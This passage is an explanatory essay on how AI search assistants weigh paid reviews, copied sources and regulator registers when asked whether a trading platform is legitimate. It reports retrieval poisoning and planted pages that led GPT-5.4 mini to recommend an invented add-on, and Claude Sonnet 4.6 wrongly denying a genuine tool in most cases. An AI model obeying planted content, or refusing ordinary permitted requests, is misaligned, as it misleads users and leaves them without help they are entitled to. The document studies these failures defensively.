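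Links can reveal a payment that the text doesn't mention. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (2026), a study of YouTube, first checked web addresses for known patterns, such as the tag Amazon gives its affiliates. This left 71% of the links unclassified, so the researchers followed each link and recorded where it redirected the browser. An assistant could do the same with a "Register Now" button if its software kept the link when extracting the page's text.

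AI agents face a similar problem with the outside tools they use. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined services that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such tools. Only 0.57% of the open services showed evidence of advertising. Of the 6,499 ads found, 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label and 64.9% had links that hid their destination. A standard ad-blocking list recognised 4.5% of the links. The paper proposes that every paid item in a tool's results should name the advertiser and the commercial relationship in a separate field. Search results could include such a field too, but an affiliate who hides a commission from readers would presumably leave it blank.

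Even when a page is clearly labelled as paid, a model may discount it too little. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" tags to products in a mock online shop. If a model would otherwise have chosen a product 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model, while an "Overall Pick" tag raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. A paid review that gives a platform 95 out of 100 resembles a product with both tags, because the score looks like an endorsement and the disclosure, if there is one, looks like a minor caveat. A small penalty is reasonable in a shop, since a sponsored product may still be good. But a model should ignore the verdict of a review that would have been favourable whatever the platform was like.

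Signs of payment give an assistant a reason to ignore a review, but they don't show that the platform is fraudulent.

### Counting each source once

Ten reviews paid for by the same party should together count as one review at most, as the earlier calculation showed. Assistants often miss this. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed an accuracy check, but 85 (33.2%) supported a claim with several pages that traced back to a single source.

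Telling a model that its sources are related is not a dependable remedy. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four older models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are reprints of one story |
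|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done well for the wrong reason. With the note, it also rejected every true claim, although it had accepted most of them when given only one report. It evidently treated the note as a warning against the claim. If it had counted the three reprints as one report, its acceptance rate would have been close to 64%.

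Software can do the counting instead, by grouping related pages and showing the model one page from each group. One way to find related pages is to compare runs of words, as developers do to remove duplicates from a training corpus. This method linked 92% of lightly edited articles to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded.

Metales and colleagues therefore also compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in each pair of articles. Their software treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. If a second review of Arbionis contained ten such details and eight of them, including the €250 deposit, were in the first review, only 20% would be new, so the software would treat the second review as a copy. This method caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles and wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of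 independent reports. The method caught 74% when the rewriting model added invented details.

The researchers then inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles. With both detectors running, phi4 accepted 9% of the false claims that spread through copies, 14% of those that spread through rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. Without the detectors, it had accepted 57% to 67%. The detectors reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 percentage points, but Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points.

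Grouping fails when several people make the same false claim without copying one another, as ten affiliates would if each invented a successful withdrawal. In a simulation of independent false reports, phi4 accepted 60% of the false claims whether or not the software grouped the reports. The thresholds also come from news reports, which usually contain many names and figures. Two honest reviews of an obscure platform might contain so few facts that the software would wrongly classify one as a copy of the other.

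Grouping paid reviews by who paid for them would work better. Software could follow the sign-up links and treat every review that leads to the same platform as part of that platform's advertising, whoever wrote it. None of these experiments tested this.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes another method. Software divides the retrieved passages into groups, the model answers from each group alone, and the software combines the answers. One bad passage can then spoil only one answer. A newer system, *PRA-RAG* (2026), combines small samples of the retrieved texts. By default, its tests retrieve eight texts and poison 20% of them, rounded down to one text.

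Suppose an assistant answers from each of eight pages separately and takes a majority vote. If one page is promotional, the vote goes seven to one against the promoter. If six are promotional, the promoter wins six to two, and answering separately only makes the wrong answer look like a consensus. Grouping the pages by payer first would reduce the six votes to one. For Arbionis, that might leave one vote each for the promoter and the Swedish regulator, and the assistant would still have to know which to believe.

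### Training models to judge sources

A developer can instead train these habits into the model. Zhao and colleagues broke the task into a series of checks on whether an answer cites anything, cites more than one source, uses independent sources, and deals properly with any conflict between them. They trained a small model to grade answers on these checks, and its grades were correct in 83.9% of test cases. They then used its grades to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write better answers. The share of answers that passed the independence check rose from 31.4% to 61.7% when graded with a separate, stronger model.

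The grades measure how an answer uses its sources, so a false answer can still score well. When all the retrieved pages come from one source, no honest answer can pass the independence check, and the model can only get a better grade by fooling the grader into accepting copies as independent. This will often happen in searches for a new trading platform, so a developer would need to reward answers that admit the pages share one source.

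Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not its prompt repeated a claim. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences between sources. Prompts alone had not been enough. However, their models always had a more credible source to prefer, and an assistant may not have one for a new platform.

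In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained software to lower the ranking of pages rewritten to appeal to language models. They also gave the answering model a list of lessons from earlier successes and failures. Across five models and seven rewriting methods, the average attack success rate fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, and the models still used 94.12% of the good evidence.

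Those figures are impressive, but they are based on a single rewritten page among honest ones. The software also learns to recognise a style of writing, which an ordinary paid review may not have. If an honest start-up hired a GEO firm, its page might have that style, and the software would move it down the results along with the manipulators' pages.

### Checking registers and warning lists

All these methods judge pages by their text, their links or their publisher. A regulator's records offer something more useful, because a promoter can't add a platform to them or take it off. A careful check would have several steps:

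1. Establish the user's country and the platform's legal name and web address.
2. Look for the firm in that country's register, and see whether its permission covers the service it is offering.
3. Compare the platform's web address and phone number with those in the register.
4. Search the warning lists of the user's country, the country where the platform claims to have its office, and other countries.
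5. Tell the user which lists the assistant searched and when.

A platform's absence from a warning list is weak evidence that it is legitimate, though people often take it as good news. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unfamiliar platforms are legitimate and 900 are frauds. Regulators have listed 30% of the frauds and, by mistake, 0.1% of the legitimate firms. A search would find no warning for 630 frauds and 99.9 legitimate firms. The chance that an unlisted platform is legitimate is therefore 99.9 ÷ 729.9, or about 14%, compared with 10% before the search. A listed platform is almost certainly a fraud, since the list contains about 2,700 frauds for every legitimate firm.

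The register is more informative when there is no warning. The table also assumes that 95% of legitimate firms are in the register the assistant searches, 5% of frauds use the name of a firm in it, and only 0.1% of frauds match that firm's contact details as well.

| Result of the search | Chance that the platform is legitimate |
|---|---|
| No search yet | 10% |
| No warning, when regulators have listed 2% of frauds | 10.2% |
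| No warning, when they have listed 30% | 13.7% |
| No warning, when they have listed 80% | 35.7% |
| Name is not in the register | 0.6% |
| Name is in the register | 68% |
| Name and contact details match the register | 99% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from clone firms, which copy the identity of a genuine firm. The FCA advises people to reply to unexpected contacts using the details in its Firm Checker, and an assistant should take the address from the register rather than the platform's website. Comparing addresses also keeps the assistant from applying a warning about another site to an honest firm with the same name.

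Jurisdiction complicates both searches. A firm's absence from the British register is a strong reason for a British customer to stay away, because the FCA says almost all financial firms in the UK need its authorisation. It means much less for a customer in Dublin, because a firm licensed in one EU country can often serve customers in another. A regulator's warning is more useful in other countries. The FCA links to warning lists from overseas regulators, and the Swedish warning about Arbionis was good evidence in Ireland long before the Irish central bank published its own.

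The delay in adding new platforms to the FCA's warning list is the hardest problem to fix. The 2% row in the table might describe platforms in their first weeks, when an assistant can learn almost nothing by searching the list. The list has grown to 19,101 entries, but the FCA cautions that an unlisted firm may still be unauthorised or a scam.

The FCA's page displays 25 entries at a time, and visitors use a search box to find the rest. An assistant that only opens the page might miss a platform that is on the list and report that there is no warning. Developers could avoid this by giving the assistant a tool that searches the list, or by keeping their own copy and updating it from the FCA's feed of new warnings. Nobody appears to have published a test of an assistant with this kind of access. Such a test would cost little, and the access might well have prevented Claude's mistake about Binance's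 registration.

### Is propaganda easier than an unknown company name?

Assistants can be good at rejecting false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a summer 2026 experiment with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. When they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected them.

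On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most of the questions for which it produced a summary. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Some did, but Meta AI's answer about one story didn't mention reasons for doubt until the sixth paragraph, after presenting the story as a report from a real French magazine.

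These results probably overstate how well the same chatbots would handle an unknown trading platform. NewsGuard had a fact-check for every story in the test, and the stories were about wars and governments that journalists cover every day. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as they are for a newly invented platform name.

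Metales and colleagues found that when three identical reports contradicted a fact the models probably knew, phi4 accepted the false version 24% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%. For claims about invented people, the figures were 90%, 100% and 76%. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rate, so they could tell them apart only by the number and wording of the reports. An assistant that finds only favourable reviews of Arbionis likewise has little else to judge by.

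The NPR test offers some encouragement. The stories were recent, so the chatbots must often have relied on search results. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that in some cases the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it. Such a chatbot could also find a single notice in Swedish. Propaganda and platform names may therefore be about equally easy to check once a regulator has published a warning, but differ greatly in difficulty before then.

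### The cost to honest small firms

Giving official sources the most weight puts honest start-ups at a disadvantage, because they lack the years of press coverage that banks and large brokers have. If models also favour popular publications, as Schuster and colleagues found, start-ups are even less likely to be judged fairly. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that individuals are sometimes more credible than the official view.

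An assistant can be too suspicious. In the side test of add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, although OpenClaw is genuine and the researchers had planted nothing in the search results. An honest small broker rejected in the same way would lose customers and might never learn why.

For financial services, checking a register resolves much of this objection. A two-person advisory firm has the same kind of entry as a high-street bank, and neither needs press coverage to get one. A small authorised firm should therefore do better with an assistant that checks the register than with one that counts favourable pages, since a fraudulent competitor can buy more pages. Under the assumptions in the table, warning users about every unregistered platform would wrongly flag 5 of the 100 legitimate firms and correctly flag 855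 of the 900 frauds. The five would mostly be firms with a licence from another country or a service that needs none. An assistant could spare many of them a false accusation by saying only that it found no authorisation. That still matters to British customers, because they would have no access to the Financial Ombudsman Service or the compensation scheme if the firm failed.

The harm to fraud victims is harder to avoid. They are often the first to write about a bad platform, and they do so on forums and social media, which the models rank last. An assistant that waits for an official source may ignore a dozen people who say they can't withdraw their money. But it can't believe every complaint, because competitors can plant false ones. It needs to test complaints the same way it tests praise, by checking whether the writers seem independent, whether they describe different events, and whether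 any of them has something to sell. Fake "recovery" services, for example, write about scams to find victims who will pay for help getting their money back.

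## What should an assistant say when it cannot verify a service?

An assistant that has searched the registers and warning lists may still not know whether a platform is legitimate, especially if the platform is new. It has to answer the customer anyway. If someone in Dublin asks "Is Arbionis legit?", the answer could take four forms:

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | "Yes, Arbionis appears to be a legitimate trading platform with good security and strong reviews." |
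| Specific warning | "Don't deposit any money. The Central Bank of Ireland published a warning about Arbionis on 10 July 2026." |
| Statement that the assistant can't verify the service | "I couldn't verify Arbionis. I found no authorisation for it, and the favourable reviews share whole paragraphs." |
| General disclaimer | "Reviewers describe Arbionis as secure and easy to use. Trading carries risk, and this is not financial advice." |

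Now that a regulator has warned about Arbionis, an assistant should give the specific warning. Before then, the right answer would have been that it couldn't verify the service.

The answer is still an endorsement in effect, despite its general disclaimer. The warning that trading carries risk applies to every platform, honest or not, so the only information the customer gets about Arbionis itself is the praise. Copilot's list of casinos without identity checks, which came with a note about fraud, had the same problem.

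Researchers score such answers differently. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* counts them as endorsements. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't properly answer, can count an answer with enough caveats as declining. A developer could therefore improve a model's *AbstentionBench* score by adding disclaimers, without making its advice any safer.

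A little evidence suggests that disclaimers don't put readers off. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short pieces of advice, some with the line "This is general information, not financial advice." Trust in the financial advice averaged 3.85 out of 5. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. But the survey was small, and one of its measures looks unreliable because people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.26 out of 5 when it was prominent and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

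### How sure should an assistant be before it endorses a platform?

Suppose a customer gains *b* if the assistant endorses a legitimate platform and loses *L* if it endorses a scam. If the platform has a probability *p* of being legitimate, an endorsement is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, compared with zero for not endorsing it. The endorsement is worth giving only if *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *b*).

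With a loss of £5,000 and a gain of £200, the threshold is 5,000 ÷ 5,200, or about 96%. The gain is small because a customer who avoids one honest platform can usually find another, so all they miss is a slightly better price or service. The table applies these amounts to the chances calculated earlier for hypothetical platforms:

| What the assistant has found | Chance that the platform is legitimate | Average value of an endorsement |
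|---|---|---|
| Ten paid reviews | 10% | −£4,480 |
| The platform's name in a register | 68% | −£1,464 |
| Ten favourable reviews by independent reviewers | 92% | −£216 |
| Name and contact details that match the register | 99% | +£148 |

Only a full match with the register justifies an endorsement. Even ten honest, independent reviews would not be quite enough.

The result depends on the amounts. If the most a customer could lose were a £250 deposit, the threshold would fall to 56%, and a name in the register would be enough. But fraudulent platforms make their money from later deposits, so the minimum deposit is a poor estimate of the loss. The rule also leaves out an honest firm's loss of a customer when the assistant declines to endorse it. If that customer is worth £300 to the firm, the threshold falls to 91%, and the ten independent reviews would be just enough to meet it.

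People act on financial advice from AI, at least in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. After seeing it, 81% changed their portfolios, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final choices. If only some customers follow an endorsement, its average cost and benefit shrink by the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same.

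### Spotting fraud in a described offer

Models can be good at recognising a bad investment when someone describes it to them. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) wrote descriptions of twelve investments. Three were sound funds, three were risky but legitimate, and six were either near-certain frauds or too suspicious to recommend. One of the six was a cryptocurrency trading bot that promised 15% a month.

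Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, advised an imaginary investor in 3,360 conversations. In April 2026, 1,201 American adults did the same task, each with one of the descriptions. They weren't professional advisers, although 77.5% of them got at least four out of five questions right on a financial literacy quiz. The table shows how often people and models endorsed each type of investment in their first answer:

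| Investment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent or highly suspicious | 13–14% | 0% |
| Risky but legitimate | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Sound fund | 78.3% | 44.1% |

In half of the conversations, the investor was already keen on the idea. The models' warnings to these investors were slightly stronger than their warnings in response to a neutral question (4.64 out of 5 compared with 4.57), although Powdthavee had expected the models to soften them to please the investor. The investor then pushed back, for example by saying that a friend had done well from something similar. The models switched to endorsing a bad investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations, but some weakened their warnings. GPT-4o mini's fell the most, by an average of 2.33 points, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger.

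Under this pressure, the models dropped their warnings completely in at most 7.9% of cases, compared with 16% to 26% for people. The models' rate varied with the type of fraud and how the conversation began. But the people rated their own answers, and when GPT-4o judged what they had written to keen investors, the people's rate fell from about 16% to between 4% and 12%. The models' advantage may therefore be smaller than it looks.

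The models' 0% endorsement rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4o judged the answers and was instructed not to count an answer as an endorsement if it told the investor to check with a regulator or a professional first. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 250 of the answers under the same instructions, it found 50 endorsements, while GPT-4o had found 8. Only 22 of the 250 answers were about sound funds, so at least 20 of the 42 extra endorsements were of risky or fraudulent investments. The two judges always agreed on whether an answer contained a warning, so the results on warnings are more reliable.

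### Why a name is harder to judge than an offer

The descriptions gave the models the facts they needed. The trading bot's description mentioned that its operators were anonymous, no major regulator had registered it, and customers had to wait 90 days to withdraw money. Someone who asks "Is Arbionis legit?" gives none of these facts, and a paid review may claim the opposite. Powdthavee shows that models can draw the right conclusion from accurate information, but an assistant that looks up a new platform may not find any.

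The models' warnings were also weaker when no single detail revealed the fraud, as with a private fund that reported returns of 12% a year for nine years without a loss, even through the 2008 financial crisis. Gemini's warnings weakened the most.

Models also do worse with short messages, which contain fewer facts. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that models were inconsistent at detecting fraudulent texts and raised many false alarms. They often caught fake delivery notices with a link but struggled with messages that tried to start a conversation. In the tests for *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini labelled 351 harmless messages as scams.

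An assistant can use the models' strength by gathering facts about the offer before it considers the platform's reputation:

1. What returns does the platform promise, and could any real investment produce them?
2. Is the firm in the register of the customer's country, or of the country that it says licensed it?
3. When can customers withdraw their money, and on what conditions?
4. What do people with no stake in the platform say about it?

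The first check can work even when the only source is a paid review. Coin Insider's 2026 review reported a 6.7% return in two weeks for Coin GPT. That compounds to about 440% over a year, almost the same as the 435% that Powdthavee used as an example of an impossible return. An assistant could notice this without knowing anything else about Coin GPT.

These checks are better at ruling platforms out than at clearing them. A fraudster can advertise 7% a year and instant withdrawals, so reasonable terms on a platform's website are not a reason to trust it. Of the first three checks, only the register provides information that the platform didn't write.

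### When caution goes too far

An assistant that rejected everything would never endorse a fraud, but it would be useless to customers and unfair to honest firms. The models that Powdthavee tested came close to this with sound investments, endorsing ordinary index and bond funds less than half the time, although they rarely warned against them.

A side test in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* is a clearer example. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend OpenClaw add-ons for ten tasks with serious consequences, such as booking travel or running payroll. Each model answered twice for every task, once with real search results and once with three planted pages that praised an invented add-on.

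| Search results | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Real pages only | Denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine or safe in 8 of 10 cases, and gave no useful answer in any | Gave a sensible answer in 10 of 10 |
| Three planted pages added | Rejected the invented add-on in 10 of 10 | Accepted it in 10 of 10 and gave the command to install it |

Each model appears to do very well in one row and very badly in the other. Claude's refusals in the second row are weak evidence that it recognised the deception, because it had refused just as often when there was no deception. GPT-5.4 mini's sensible answers in the first row don't show that it could tell genuine add-ons from invented ones. Using a newer model made little difference. GPT-5.5 accepted 25 of 26 invented OpenClaw add-ons across all types of manipulation.

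Claude's denials seem to have depended on the stakes. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the add-on only read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was genuine, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It made no false denials in eleven similar tests of other software, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

Under the decision rule, Claude's mistake is usually the less harmful one, because a malicious add-on with access to a payroll could do far more damage than going without an add-on. Instead of accepting or denying, though, Claude could have written that OpenClaw is genuine but that it couldn't verify this add-on. Likewise, an assistant can report that it found no authorisation for a trading platform without calling the platform a scam.

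### Can models act on their own doubts?

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To follow the decision rule, it also has to decline to answer when its confidence is below the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models mostly don't decline in those cases.

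The researchers gave ten models one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 25 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 96% sure, as in the £5,000 example. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100 points, which raises the threshold to 99%. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

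Wang and colleagues then had software apply the rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores at high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score was still negative, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was too high for the rule to work properly. GPT-4.1 mini's averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

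Models may follow a stated confidence threshold more easily than they can work one out from a penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B declined more questions as the researchers raised the stated threshold. Without one, it typically answered unless its confidence was below about 39%, which is far too low a threshold for advice about someone's savings.

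Training can help models admit when they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests should state a confidence threshold and stop penalising models for saying "I don't know" when their confidence is below it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with penalties for wrong answers, and different penalties made the models more or less cautious. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one model for all penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reported the first single model that learned to follow different stated thresholds. With such a model, a developer could require 96% confidence for trading platforms and much less for film recommendations.

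These experiments mostly used questions with known answers. An assistant that looks up a new platform has to recognise that the evidence is insufficient, which may be harder. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that large models tend to answer even when they lack enough evidence. In one fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims where the correct verdict was insufficient or conflicting evidence.

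Earlier turns in the conversation also affect whether a model declines to answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a confident earlier answer from the assistant made Gemma less likely to decline, by 32 percentage points when the new evidence was neutral. An assistant that called a platform legitimate early in a conversation may therefore stick to that view after a search finds nothing to support it. Two other models declined more often, by 21 and 41 percentage points, when the user insisted on a claim. The researchers note that these models may have been reacting to the request to confirm the claim rather than to the user's insistence.

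For financial services, a developer can use a software check instead of relying on the model's confidence. The software could search the register and the warning lists, then allow an endorsement only if the firm's name and contact details match an entry in the register and not one on a warning list. The model would then write its answer based on the result.

### Do people act on the doubt?

Showing people a confidence score may not help them much. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw one confidence score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some the uncertain words highlighted. None of these formats made people's final answers more accurate.

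Two of the formats had worrying effects. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model in 73% of cases, compared with 67% for people who saw no scores. People who saw a score for each step opened links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56%. They may have felt that the scores made checking sources unnecessary. An assistant that writes "legitimacy: 62%" beside a platform's name could similarly discourage a customer from checking the register.

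An assistant's expressions of doubt can help people reject its errors when they accompany the answers that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces that another person had described. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. The researchers then added an exact description of each piece, and an expression of doubt on the moves they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

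In practice, an assistant doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers instead added doubt wherever the model was uncertain, it could do more harm than good, because the model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes little better than chance. A firm's absence from a register is a better basis for doubt, because it is a fact about the firm that the customer can check.

How an assistant words its doubt may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well. Where the doubt appears probably matters as well. In the NPR test, Meta AI's answer didn't give its reasons for doubt until the sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

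### A model answer

A good answer therefore starts with the conclusion, in the first person, and then gives the reasons. It states which records the assistant searched and what it didn't find, explains what it knows about who paid for the reviews, and tells the customer where to check. An assistant in Dublin could have written something like this about Arbionis before any regulator had issued a warning:

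> I couldn't verify that Arbionis is an authorised company, so I don't recommend depositing money with it. I searched the Central Bank of Ireland's register today and found no firm with that name, and I found no authorisation in the country where Arbionis says it is based. I found no official warnings either, but regulators often take months to warn about a new platform. The favourable reviews don't settle the question, because several share whole paragraphs and one publisher says it may earn commission from its links. I couldn't find out who paid for the others. If Arbionis tells you it has a licence, you can ask which regulator granted it and look for the firm in that regulator's register. I suggest contacting the firm using the details listed there, because fraudsters sometimes copy the names of genuine companies. If you can't find a matching entry, I recommend not sending any money, not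 even a small first deposit.
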